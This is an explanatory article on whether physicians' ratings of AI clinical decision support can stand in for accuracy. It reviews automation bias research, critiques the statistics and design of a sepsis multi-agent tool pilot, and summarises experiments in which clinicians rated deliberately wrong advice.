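# Whether physicians' ratings of AI advice can stand in for its accuracy

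## What ratings, accuracy and automation bias are

A physician rating is a score that a doctor gives to software or its advice, usually from 1 to 5. Researchers who build medical AI tools often collect these ratings because they need only ask a few colleagues to look at some cases and fill in a form. They can then report that physicians found the tool accurate and useful. Accuracy is the share of the tool's answers that are correct. Whether ratings can stand in for accuracy depends largely on how often physicians notice wrong advice, and decades of research on automation give reason to doubt that they notice it reliably.

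The tools discussed here are forms of clinical decision support, software that advises a clinician on a particular patient's diagnosis or treatment, such as an alert that appears when a doctor orders two drugs that interact badly. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on diagnostic reasoning, distinguishes decision support, which supplies an interpretation, from instruments such as laboratory analysers, which supply a value for the clinician to interpret. Many newer tools run on a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. A multi-agent tool gives several instances of a language model different roles on one case (infectious disease specialist, pharmacist and so on) and combines their outputs. One example is MATEC, a sepsis tool that ten physicians rated.

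### What a rating measures

Most ratings come from Likert items. A Likert item is a statement with an ordered set of answers, for example:

> The treatment recommendation for this patient was accurate.
> 1 = strongly disagree, 2 = disagree, 3 = neither, 4 = agree, 5 = strongly agree

Suppose the tool recommends an antibiotic that interacts dangerously with a medicine listed in the patient's chart, but the physician overlooks the medicine and rates the advice 5. The advice is wrong, but the rating is still a valid measure of perceived accuracy, which is how correct a rater believes the advice to be.

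Measuring accuracy requires a reference standard, an independent basis for judging an answer right or wrong, such as a confirmed diagnosis or the verdict of an expert panel that has not seen the AI's answer. Accuracy is the share of checked answers that are correct by that standard, so an error lowers it whether or not any rater noticed the error.

On the same form, raters often also score the advice's perceived usefulness (how much they think it would help in practice), their satisfaction (how much they liked using the tool) and their trust (roughly, their willingness to depend on it). All of these can rise while accuracy stays the same, for instance if the developers improve the layout. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reports a survey of 57 clinicians, of whom 63% agreed that AI makes care more efficient and 79% agreed that overreliance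 on it puts patients at risk. Three quarters expressed trust in AI for stable ward patients, compared with 44% for critically ill patients in intensive care. These attitudes are reasonable, but they don't measure how often any particular system was right.

An accurate tool may do little for its users. In the one randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning that Sánchez found, physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and physicians without it scored 74%, while the model working alone scored 92%. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether a tool is useful as well as accurate, but answering that requires separate evidence.

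### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice instead of checking for oneself. It leads to commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine invented patients using a simulated prescribing system. Each patient's list of drugs included one that was plainly unsafe for that patient. In some scenarios the software gave no alert for the unsafe drug and a false alert for a safe one. Students made an omission error if they prescribed the unsafe drug, and a commission error if they withheld the safe drug because of the alert.

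The students in that experiment believed they were helping to evaluate a system under development. The researchers told them that its alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check them against a built-in drug reference, but the students still followed the false alert in most of the scenarios that had one. This matters for rating studies because a physician whom a developer asks to try out an AI tool is in a similar position. However, the students were less experienced than physicians, and most rated their own knowledge of medicines as only fair.

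*Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, which summarises the evidence for legal readers, traces the research to aviation, with later work on bail decisions, health care and the military. For some time researchers treated automation bias separately from complacency, the failure to monitor an automated system closely enough. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both and argued that they overlap, with attention central to each. They found automation bias in novices and experts, and in individuals and teams, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

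Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), in *Automation bias*, reviewed evidence from several fields with a focus on health care. Of the 13,821 papers they retrieved, 74 met their criteria. Workload, time pressure, task complexity, and the user's trust in the system and experience of the task all affected the bias. They listed training, making users accountable for their decisions, and changing where advice appears on the screen among the measures that might reduce it. Their inclusion of training is slightly at odds with Parasuraman and Manzey's review, though the two are compatible if training weakens the bias without removing it. Either way, investigators should not assume that a briefing has eliminated the bias.

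Raters may accept wrong advice even when they have the facts in front of them. Lyell and colleagues cite human-factors studies in which some people followed wrong advice after looking at all the information that contradicted it, an effect known as "looking but not seeing".

Experiments on automation bias mostly measured decisions rather than ratings, so their findings may not carry over to rating studies. A physician who would follow a wrong recommendation would probably also rate it as accurate. Physicians seem even more likely to miss omissions, because a diagnosis the tool never mentioned isn't there for them to rate. However, someone who only has to judge the advice may read it more critically than someone who is also running a ward. The direct test is to plant deliberately wrong recommendations among correct ones and see how physicians rate them.

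### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. It defines trust as the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. *In AI We Trust?* (2019) describes this as the most widely used definition in empirical work on people and machines. A clinician's reliance is whether they accept, change or reject advice. Lee and See held that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for its users to understand completely.

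A questionnaire suits trust, since only the person concerned can report an attitude. It suits reliance badly, as *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) points out, and there the better method is to watch what people do. One such measure is the weight of advice. A person makes an estimate, sees the advice, and then makes a final estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

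Weight of advice measures how far a physician moves toward a recommendation, from 0 (no change) to 1 (adopting it outright). A physician who would have given 10 mg, sees a recommendation of 20 mg and settles on 15 mg has a weight of advice of 0.5.

People can rely on AI without trusting it. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) discusses "reliance without trust", in which a physician might delegate a prediction to a medical AI despite having little or no trust in it, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier findings that people accept advice from systems they have reservations about. A lukewarm trust score is therefore weak evidence that clinicians will catch the tool's mistakes. Clinicians can also rely on AI too little. In the experiment with dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision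 Support Systems* (2025), participants switched in only 10% of the cases where their own answer was wrong and the AI's was right (139 of 1,384).

Like trust, the rate at which clinicians accept advice does not measure its accuracy. Clinicians can accept or reject both right and wrong advice, and an acceptance rate does not distinguish accepting right advice from accepting wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore treats the appropriateness of reliance as a separate question, and answering it requires knowing whether the advice was correct. It also warns that a person may trust a system highly just because its answers match their own, without having assessed them.

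Health care research tends to measure trust by asking people about it. Of the 140 studies in the scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), 57 measured trust explicitly, and 41 of those used self-report. Some studies record both self-reported trust and decisions. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) had 59 nurses and 9 physicians work through 21 short cases, and recorded a three-item trust score alongside each decision to accept or reject the advice.

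### How studies use physicians

The best overview of rating studies is an August 2026 scoping review, *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care Settings* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026). It found 71 studies in which people judged language models' health-related answers. Of these, 26 were clinical and 45 concerned public health, which here includes patient education. The search went back to 2016 but found no eligible studies from before 2023. There were 6 from that year, 32 from 2024 and 33 from the first seven months of 2025. These figures show that use of the method grew fast, but they cannot show what share of all evaluations depend on it, because the review left out studies without human judges.

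Five-point Likert scales appear in 11 of the clinical studies and 13 of the public health studies. These counts are probably low, because the review lists studies that combined several methods separately, and some of those also used five-point scales. Forty-seven of the 71 studies had five raters or fewer, and 22 of those had only one or two. Raters assessed accuracy in more studies than any other quality, but they assessed the potential for harm in only 2 of the 26 clinical studies.

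The labels on the scales also vary in meaning between studies. Yang and colleagues had to classify "usefulness" as relevance in one study, completeness in another and clarity in a third, depending on how each study defined the word. Five studies gave no definitions. Two papers that both report a usefulness score of 4.3 may therefore be measuring different things.

"Physicians evaluated the tool" can describe quite different work, and it helps to ask which of three roles the physicians had:

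- **A user giving an impression** tries the tool or reads its output and fills in the form. The result is an opinion, and the user's own knowledge is the only check on the advice.
- **A grader with a rubric** scores each output against written criteria. Rubrics that the researchers wrote themselves appear in 23 of the 71 studies. How much a rubric helps depends on what is in it. If it contains the correct answer, the grader is comparing the output with a reference standard. If it only describes what a "mostly accurate" answer looks like, the grader still has to supply the medicine from memory, with the AI's version already in view.
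- **An author of the answer key** decides what is correct before seeing any AI output. The prescribing experiment used clinicians in this way. Four hospital doctors, a pharmacology registrar and two pharmacists advised on the scenarios, a consultant physician reviewed them independently, and a clinical pharmacist graded how dangerous each built-in error was.

All three use clinical expertise, but only the answer key provides a standard for accuracy that the tool's output cannot have influenced. If a paper reports "expert evaluation" without saying which role the experts had, readers can't tell whether the result is an opinion or a measurement of accuracy.

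### Three jobs a rating might do

People may use ratings in place of accuracy for three purposes, and ratings can work for one but fail for another. The first is to estimate how often a tool is right, such as nine times in ten. The second is to rank two tools in order to choose between them; 38 of the 71 studies in the scoping review were comparative. The third is to identify individual wrong answers, so that someone can correct them or stop using the tool for that kind of case.

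In an invented example, raters score the answers of three tools on 1,000 cases each, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as judging the answer correct. The raters judge 95% of correct answers to be correct, which is their rater sensitivity. Their rater specificity, the share of incorrect answers they judge to be incorrect, is 40% for tools A and B. Tool C is as accurate as tool B, but its answers are more persuasively written, and rater specificity for it drops to 10%.

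| Tool | Answers that are correct | Wrong answers that raters accept | Answers that raters judge correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 60 of 100 | 915 |
| B | 700 | 180 of 300 | 845 |
| C | 700 | 270 of 300 | 935 |

The raters accept 91.5% of tool A's answers, which is close to its true accuracy of 90%, but only by luck, because the wrong answers they accept happen to offset the right answers they reject. The same raters overestimate tool B's accuracy by more than 14 points. They correctly rank A above B, but the true gap of 20 points shrinks to 7 in their ratings, which a small study could easily miss. They wrongly rank tool C above A. In every row, including tool A's, they accept most of the wrong answers.

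Even quite lenient ratings can rank two tools correctly, as long as the raters are equally lenient towards both. High inter-rater agreement, meaning that different raters give the same output similar scores, does not show that they are, because raters who are all misled by the same fluent paragraph will also agree with one another.

Ratings can also separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly without their mean showing how often the tool is right. Suppose one rater gives every correct answer a 4 and every wrong answer a 3, while a more generous colleague gives 5s and 4s. If the tool is right 70% of the time, the first rater's mean is 3.7 and the second's is 4.7. Neither mean can be converted to a percentage correct until someone has checked at least some of the answers against a reference standard.

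## Read what a survey measured: a sepsis tool rated by ten physicians

In *Application of MATEC (Multi-AI Agent Team Care) Framework in Sepsis Care*, Cho, Woo and colleagues (2025) report that ten physicians found their multi-agent tool "very accurate". Nobody in the study compared the tool's answers with known correct ones. The paper is good to practise on because it is short, reports its ratings in enough detail to redo the statistics, and draws a conclusion about errors that the ratings can't support.

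### The tool and the session

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Treating it well takes several kinds of specialist. Cho and colleagues designed MATEC, a system of AI agents, for rural and under-resourced hospitals that lack these specialists. Its core team has ten agents, of which five act as doctors, four act as other health professionals, and one predicts risk. Prompts (written instructions to the language model) give the agents their roles, and the system can retrieve reference material from a database.

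A user enters a patient's details and a question. Four doctor agents, for emergency medicine, hospital medicine, infectious disease and critical care, each list possible diagnoses, choose the most likely and propose treatment. A fifth doctor agent, the Senior Physician, combines their answers. Its instructions are to verify facts and screen for hallucinations (statements that a model made up or that its sources do not support). It then gives a final diagnosis and care plan, and summarises where the other doctors agreed and differed. The remaining agents cover areas such as nursing, drug doses, social needs and the risk of deterioration, and users can consult 33 more specialist agents.

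Ten attending physicians in hospital or internal medicine at a teaching hospital rated the tool. Each used the web version for about 40 minutes and answered six questions on a scale from 1 (unfavourable) to 5 (favourable). They chose their own cases, some from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and some from invented descriptions of patients with sepsis. Six physicians rated accuracy 4 and four rated it 5. Four rated usefulness 4 and four rated it 5. The median was 4 for both.

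Each physician gave one accuracy score for the whole session, so someone who read eight sound care plans and one dangerous one would have had to rate them all with a single number. Cho and colleagues do not report how many outputs any physician read. Even if someone later checked every output against a reference standard, the scores would not show which errors the physicians had noticed.

The wording of the scale matters too. The paper describes a 4, one step above neutral, as "very accurate" and a 5 as "highly accurate". The abstract uses the phrase for a 4. If the form had the same labels, a physician who thought the tool fairly accurate had to choose between neutral and "very accurate".

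### What the P value tests

Cho and colleagues report P = 0.005 for accuracy, and a reader could easily take this as strong evidence that the tool is accurate. It comes from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which they used to compare the ratings with the neutral score of 3. The calculation takes three steps:

1. Subtract 3 from each rating. This gives six differences of 1 and four differences of 2.
2. Rank the differences by size, with ties sharing the average rank. The six 1s share ranks 1 to 6, so each gets 3.5. The four 2s share ranks 7 to 10, so each gets 8.5.
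3. Add up the ranks of the positive differences: 6 × 3.5 + 4 × 8.5 = 55. This is the highest total that ten ratings can reach.

The null hypothesis is that the ratings are symmetric about a chosen value, here the neutral rating of 3 (R Project, *Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests*). Under this hypothesis, each rating was as likely to fall a given distance above neutral as the same distance below it, and the expected total is 27.5. The P value is the probability, if the hypothesis is true, of a total at least as far from 27.5 as the one observed. Ten ratings can then fall above or below neutral in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns. Only two of these, all above and all below, are as extreme as the actual result, so the exact P value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002.

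The published figure is higher because of the software. Older versions of R, the statistics program that Cho and colleagues used, switched to a normal approximation when ratings were tied, as Wolfgang (2021), in *about a p-value < 2.2e-16*, explained on the R-help mailing list by quoting the manual of the time. With the corrections for ties and continuity described in Real Statistics' *Wilcoxon Signed-Ranks Test for Paired Samples*, the approximation gives:

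variance = (10 × 11 × 21)/24 − [(6³ − 6) + (4³ − 4)]/48 = 96.25 − 5.625 = 90.625

z = (55 − 27.5 − 0.5)/√90.625 ≈ 2.84

P ≈ 0.005

Anyone who repeats the test in a current version of R should get 0.002 instead, because it now computes exact values for tied data.

The paper's arithmetic is therefore sound, but it tests only whether the physicians leaned towards the favourable side of neutral. Any ten ratings above 3 give an exact P value of 0.002, or one between 0.002 and 0.005 under the approximation. The calculation doesn't use the share of outputs that were correct, so a tool that was right 95% of the time and one that was right 60% of the time would get the same P value if ten physicians rated them equally.

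In a sample this small, the P value reflects little more than the number of raters who chose a score above neutral. The table shows the same method's results when the other raters all choose 3, the neutral score, and the favourable ratings are split about evenly between 4 and 5. Older versions of R dropped the neutral scores.

| Raters above neutral | P value | MATEC question with the same reported P value |
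|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0.005 | Accuracy |
| 9 of 10 | 0.007 | Consistency of responses |
| 8 of 10 | 0.01 | Usefulness |
| 7 of 10 | 0.02 | Usefulness of the "care gap" analysis |
| 6 of 6 | 0.03 | Usefulness compared with other language models |

For usefulness, the reported P value of 0.01 fits only if the remaining two physicians gave a 3. The last row comes from the six physicians who had used tools such as ChatGPT. Their median was 4.5, higher than the median for accuracy, but the P value is larger because fewer people answered. They were also comparing MATEC with their experience of other tools, since the study did not run another model on the same cases.

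### Cases without an answer key

Letting physicians choose the cases makes the demonstration realistic, but it weakens the ratings as evidence about accuracy. Some will have picked textbook cases that almost any system would get right, and others may have picked difficult ones, so the tool's score depends partly on which cases they chose.

Journal cases usually come with a published diagnosis, so the researchers could have measured accuracy by counting how often MATEC's final diagnosis matched it. However, a language model's training data may include well-known published cases. For an invented patient, the only standard was the physician's own judgement, unless the case's writer had also supplied an answer.

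Physicians' diagnoses of sepsis vary widely. Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016), in *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*, asked 94 physicians, most of them intensive care specialists, to classify the patients in five written cases. Agreement was poor, with a kappa of 0.29 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For a patient with suspected pneumonia and heart failure, 34% diagnosed septic shock and 30% chose "none of the above". The exception was a case that the researchers had made unmistakable, where 90 of the 94 agreed. Despite the poor agreement overall, the physicians were at least somewhat confident in 93% of their diagnoses.

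Rhee and colleagues asked physicians to classify cases, and physicians may agree more about how to treat such a patient than about what to call the illness. The official definitions of sepsis have changed since the survey, though they still rely on a clinician's judgement of whether infection is present. Even so, a rating of "accurate" on an ambiguous sepsis case may mean only that MATEC's output matched the physician's own opinion, and a colleague might have marked the same output wrong.

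The paper's sample output shows how much the ratings depend on the marking rules. For a patient with an infected heart valve, the senior agent recommends "broad-spectrum IV antibiotics (e.g., Vancomycin)". Vancomycin is a reasonable drug to start in this patient, but it is a poor example of a broad-spectrum drug because it acts against only Gram-positive bacteria, one of the two main groups. One physician might overlook the slip and another might count it as an error, and a single score at the end of 40 minutes would not show which had happened.

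### Did the agents catch each other's mistakes?

Cho and colleagues conclude from the high accuracy rating that "multiple agents cross-verifying outputs can effectively minimize errors and hallucinations". To support this, the study would have to show that the outputs contained few errors, and fewer than the same model makes without cross-checking. It measured neither the number of errors nor the effect of cross-checking on it. All the physicians used the full system, so even perfect answers could have come from a good underlying model, helpful reference documents or easy cases.

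Ratings could also rise by more than accuracy does. If the senior agent removes contradictions and obvious blunders, the remaining errors will tend to be plausible ones, which physicians are least likely to notice. The summary may raise ratings further by presenting the specialists as all in agreement, which could be persuasive in itself.

Direct tests of the idea have had mixed results. Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, compared a single model with three multi-agent designs, using four language models and three clinical tasks. They split each system's written reasoning into individual claims and used another model to check the claims against source material, validating its verdicts against human annotators. The multi-agent version scored better on the task in 23 of 36 comparisons. Hallucinations decreased in four comparisons,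 all with the same language model, and increased in eight. In the other 24, the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

One of their designs resembles MATEC's doctor team. Three specialist agents answer separately, and a moderator keeps only the conclusions that at least two of them support. On medical exam questions, this reduced the share of hallucinated claims from 15.3% to 13.1% for GPT-5.4-mini but raised it from 29.7% to 32.6% for a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. Going from three agents to seven made little difference. Replacing the model that wrote the final answer had a much larger effect. In a layered design where every agent ran on the Llama model, switching the final agent to GPT-5.4-mini cut the share of claims that contradicted the reference from 14.8% to 4.4%, about what GPT-5.4-mini achieved alone. By analogy, MATEC's error rate may depend more on the model behind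 its senior agent than on the size of the team.

In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) used an automated auditor to examine agents' discussions of 14,400 cases across six multi-agent systems. In 98% of cases it found agents repeating their initial views instead of going back to the evidence, and in 5% it found a wrong consensus overriding a minority that was right. The auditor somewhat overreports these problems, since medical experts rejected 48 of the 200 positive findings they reviewed. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but discussion among agents clearly does not always amount to independent checking.

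The results show that the benefit of cross-checking varies too much between systems to assume it for a new one, but they don't show that MATEC's cross-checking fails. Unlike the systems that Jang and colleagues tested, MATEC can look things up, which might give its senior agent a better basis for catching errors.

### A study that could have tested the claim

The same ten physicians could have produced much better evidence in about the same time. Together they spent about 400 minutes with the tool, enough for perhaps 80 judgements at five minutes each. The researchers could first have chosen the cases and set the number of outputs, so that they could count errors out of a known total. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026), an evaluation of a multi-agent tool for patient follow-up, at least reports that it used 400 real question-and-answer pairs and that physicians reviewed 85 of them blinded.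 Physicians who had not seen MATEC's output could then have written the answer key, including rules for what counts as an error.

To isolate the effect of cross-checking, the study also needed to test a single copy of the same language model with the same reference documents. This comparison is essential because a team of agents often does no better than a single model. In *MedAgentBoard* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025), multi-agent systems did not consistently beat the best single models on written medical questions, although they completed more of the steps in some data-analysis tasks. A fair comparison would also give the single model a similar amount of computation, for example by letting it attempt each case several times, since some of a team's advantage may come from the extra attempts.

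Finally, the raters should not know which system wrote which answer. Headings such as "Areas of Consensus" would reveal which answers came from MATEC, so both sets would first need the same format. Blinding would keep any preference for the new tool from affecting the ratings, but raters could still miss errors in either set.

### What a pilot can show

It is fairer to judge the MATEC study as a small pilot than as a full trial. Cho and colleagues call MATEC a proof of concept, say that it "can potentially be useful" and ask for more studies. *Pilot and feasibility studies come of age!* says that a pilot can properly test questionnaires and find out whether an intervention is acceptable, but not show that it works. By that standard, the study produced findings that a developer can act on. Ten busy physicians could use the system, and most saw a use for it. They especially liked its ready-made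 question templates, which got a median rating of 5, the highest of the six questions.

The P values added little to the ratings. *What is a pilot or feasibility study?* (Arain, Campbell and colleagues, 2010) followed up an earlier review that had advised researchers to analyse pilot studies mainly descriptively and readers to treat any hypothesis tests in them with caution. "All ten physicians chose 4 or 5" is more informative than "P = 0.005" and less likely to mislead.

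A pilot study should still look for errors. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* lists safety as one of the four main concerns of DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for early clinical trials of AI decision support. The others are clinical utility, human factors and preparation for larger trials. Cho and colleagues tested MATEC on published and invented cases, so no patient was at risk, but even in a pilot they could easily have counted the wrong or dangerous recommendations. The only limitation they discuss is that agent technology is young and changing fast.

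### A pilot that kept satisfaction and accuracy apart

Corga da Silva, Romano and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study, *DR. INFO at the Point of Care*, and interpreted it more carefully. DR. INFO is an AI assistant that searches medical sources and answers clinicians' questions with citations. Twenty-five physicians and four medical students in Portugal used it in their ordinary work on five days over two weeks. They rated it 4.27 out of 5 for saving time and 4.16 for supporting decisions. All the authors work for the company that makes DR. INFO.

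The headline result was a Net Promoter Score of 81.2. Participants rate how likely they are to recommend a product from 0 to 10, and the score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or below. Only 16 of the 29 participants answered, and 13 of them gave a 9 or 10. Corga da Silva and colleagues recalculated the score under different assumptions about the 13 who did not answer. If all of them would have given a 7 or 8, it falls to 44.8, which the abstract describes as conservative. If all of them would have given 6 or less, it falls to 0. The true value could lie anywhere in that range or above it, and the score does not measure how often DR. INFO was right.

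The paper names the lack of any independent check on the answers as its most significant limitation and states that "Physician satisfaction does not constitute evidence of clinical correctness". It cites a score of 0.68 on 1,000 difficult test conversations from a separate benchmark, but cautions that this cannot verify the answers participants received. The benchmark also gives credit for qualities such as completeness and communication, so the score does not mean that 68% of the answers were correct.

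The ratings also varied with experience. Medical students rated the tool 4.75 on average for decision support, residents 4.43 and attending physicians 3.94. The groups were small, and the overall link with years of practice narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.055). Corga da Silva and colleagues suggest that the tool may be particularly useful to people in training. But experienced physicians may have noticed more of its mistakes. The ratings fit both explanations, so deciding between them would require checking the tool's answers.

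### Questions to ask about any such survey

- How many outputs did the raters judge, and does each score belong to one output or to a whole session?
- Who chose the cases, and would a weak system also have done well on them?
- Who decided what the correct answers were, and had they already seen the tool's output?
- What was the exact wording of each question, and what did the points on the scale mean?
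- If there is a P value, what were the ratings compared with: a neutral score, another tool or a known error rate?
- Did the raters judge a simpler alternative on the same cases without knowing which was which?
- How many people started the study, how many answered the final question, and what happens to the result if the others were unhappy?
- Who recruited the raters, and do the authors have a stake in the tool?
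- Does the conclusion describe what physicians thought of the tool, or does it go on to claim that the tool makes few errors?

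## Check whether clinicians rate wrong advice lower than right advice

Ratings can indicate whether advice is accurate only if clinicians rate wrong advice lower than right advice. The rating gap is the difference between the average ratings of right and wrong advice in experiments that include both. If the gap is zero, the ratings can't be used to check accuracy, however high they are.

Few studies report whether clinicians rate wrong advice lower than right advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of clinicians using AI advice, each with at least 30 participants. Twenty measured attitudes such as trust or perceived usefulness, and 13 gave separate results for correct and incorrect advice. The review cites only two studies for the finding that clinicians rated correct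 advice as more useful. Most of the 45 studies concerned images or video and only three used language models, so there is even less evidence on written advice.

### Radiologists and other physicians reading X-rays

The best-designed test, one of those two, is *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021). It asked 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight patients from a chest X-ray and a short history. Each case came with written findings and a proposed diagnosis, and for two of the eight these were wrong. The researchers randomly chose which two for each participant, so the same X-ray came with right advice for some people and wrong advice for others. The gap therefore can't be due to the wrong advice landing on harder cases. The researchers also wrote plausible findings to support each wrong diagnosis and consulted six other radiologists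 to make sure the advice was believable.

Participants answered four questions about each case on a scale from 1 to 7: how much they agreed with the findings, how useful the findings were, how much they trusted the source, and whether they would consult it again. The researchers combined the answers into one quality rating. Only the question about agreement comes close to measuring perceived accuracy.

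On a seven-point scale, radiologists rated wrong advice 1.00 point lower than right advice, and the other physicians rated it 0.40 points lower. Both gaps are unlikely to be due to chance (P < 0.001 and P = 0.002), but neither is large. The scale spans six points from bottom to top, so the gaps cover 17% of the range for radiologists and 7% for the other physicians.

Wrong advice had a much bigger effect on diagnoses. Radiologists' diagnostic accuracy was about 40 percentage points lower with wrong advice than with right advice, and the other physicians' was about 38 points lower. Among radiologists, 28% rejected both of the wrong diagnoses they saw and another 28% accepted both. Among the other physicians, 17% rejected both and 42% accepted both. So radiologists accepted half of all the wrong diagnoses they saw, and the other physicians accepted 62%.

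The experiment also varied the apparent source of the advice. Human experts wrote all of it, but half the participants believed it came from an AI model called CHEST-AI and the rest believed it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when it carried the AI label, roughly half the drop caused by a real error, but the label had no detectable effect on their diagnoses. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, that the ratings may not have reflected what the radiologists thought, or that some radiologists gave the answers they considered socially acceptable.

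The label's effect isn't stable either. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), a follow-up by the same group, used only correct advice and found that physicians rated AI advice higher than human advice. An evaluator who compares ratings of an AI tool with ratings of human colleagues could therefore be measuring opinions about AI, with no way to predict which side those opinions would favour.

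### Trusting advice less and accepting it anyway

The vignette experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, with 68 nurses and physicians, provides a second estimate. Each participant saw one of two series of cases, with 10 correct recommendations and 11 deliberately wrong ones. The trust score was the average of three ratings from 1 to 7 for how much participants trusted the recommendation, how transparent they found it and how likely they were to act on it.

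Trust was 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations than for correct ones, after adjustment for factors such as how difficult the participant found the case. Participants still accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of the 680 correct ones (16%).

Both series began with four correct recommendations, and the fifth was wrong. In one series, average trust fell from 5.38 on the fourth case to 3.56 on the fifth, before anyone had learned that the advice was wrong. The drop was much larger than the overall gap, but 16 of the 34 participants still accepted the recommendation. Someone looking only at the ratings might mistakenly conclude that the group had caught the error.

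Two patterns could produce these averages. Most people may have felt slightly uneasy about the wrong advice, scored it slightly lower and often accepted it anyway. Or some people may have noticed the error and scored the advice very low, while the rest missed it and scored the advice like any other. Choudhury and colleagues did not test which of these happened. Under the second pattern, a high score from someone who missed the error gives no warning that the advice is wrong.

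*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) provides some support for the second pattern. In the experiment, 85 doctors and medical students judged AI findings on chest X-rays, with an AI that was right 70% of the time. When a case came with an explanation, they rated from 1 to 7 how useful the explanation had been in deciding whether the AI was right. They gave higher ratings when their own decision was correct, as an evaluator would hope, but also when they agreed with the AI. If ratings partly reflect agreement, a physician persuaded by a wrong answer will tend to rate it well.

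Clinicians may also agree more often with advice they trust less. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), clinicians reported less trust in the advice of some AI tools than in a familiar clinical scoring rule, but were more likely to agree with the AI.

The figures from the vignette experiment need some caution, for several reasons:

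- **The participants were mostly nurses.** Nurses do not ordinarily make all of the diagnoses and treatment decisions that the cases called for, so physicians might have done better.
- **Participants learned the right answer after each case** and won or lost points for their decision. Real users rarely get such prompt feedback, and few would keep using a tool that was wrong more than half the time. Both features probably made participants more suspicious than ordinary users would be.
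- **Correctness was not randomised.** Each case always came with the same recommendation, so part of the gap may reflect the particular cases that had wrong advice or their place in the sequence.
- **Some rejections were missing answers.** One series had a 45-second limit, and the researchers counted 50 unrecorded decisions as rejections. Leaving these out raises the acceptance of wrong advice slightly, to 374 of 724 (52%), and lowers the rejection of correct advice to 86 of 654 (13%).

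Clinicians do not always accept wrong advice this readily. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. When their answer was correct and the AI contradicted it, they kept it 86% of the time.

### Where the gap is widest

The table compares the two experiments. The intervals for the X-ray study are calculated from its published standard errors, and the acceptance counts from the shares given above. The questions differed between the two studies, so the comparison is rough.

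| Raters | Rating gap in points, on a 1–7 scale (95% interval) | Wrong recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists (Gaube and colleagues) | 1.00 (0.8 to 1.2) | 137 of 276 (50%) |
| Internal and emergency physicians (Gaube and colleagues) | 0.40 (0.2 to 0.6) | 158 of 254 (62%) |
| Nurses and physicians (Choudhury and colleagues) | 0.77 (0.5 to 1.0) | 374 of 748 (50%) |

Specialists' ratings clearly carried more information in the X-ray study, where both groups saw the same cases. An exploratory analysis of the vignette experiment is consistent with this. The gap between ratings of right and wrong advice was 0.70 points wider among participants with more than ten years of experience, and 0.33 points narrower on cases participants found difficult. The experiment had only 68 participants, so these two figures are best treated as leads for further research.

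If these results hold up, ratings are the least reliable guide to accuracy where clinicians most need help. That is a problem for a tool like MATEC, which is meant for hospitals without specialists. MATEC's raters judged some advice on infectious disease and critical care, which were not their fields. On those questions, they may have been more like the raters in the second row of the table than those in the first.

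### Too weak to clear a single answer

Even if clinicians rate right advice higher than wrong advice on average, their ratings can be of little use for judging a single recommendation, because the ratings of right and wrong advice overlap. The amount of overlap depends on the size of the average gap relative to the spread of scores. In the vignette experiment, the gap was 0.42 standard deviations. If the scores for right and wrong recommendations each follow a bell curve with that separation, the two curves overlap heavily.

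When one right and one wrong recommendation are picked at random, the right one has the higher score about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the scores were meaningless. An evaluator who treated every score below the midpoint between the average scores for right and wrong recommendations as a warning would catch about 58% of the wrong ones, but would also flag about 42% of the right ones.

For a tool that is usually right, a good score then adds little reassurance. Out of 1,000 answers from a tool with 90% accuracy:

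- 100 are wrong, and about 42 of these get a score above the cut-off
- 900 are right, and about 525 of these get a score above the cut-off
- so 42 of the 567 well-rated answers, or 7%, are wrong.

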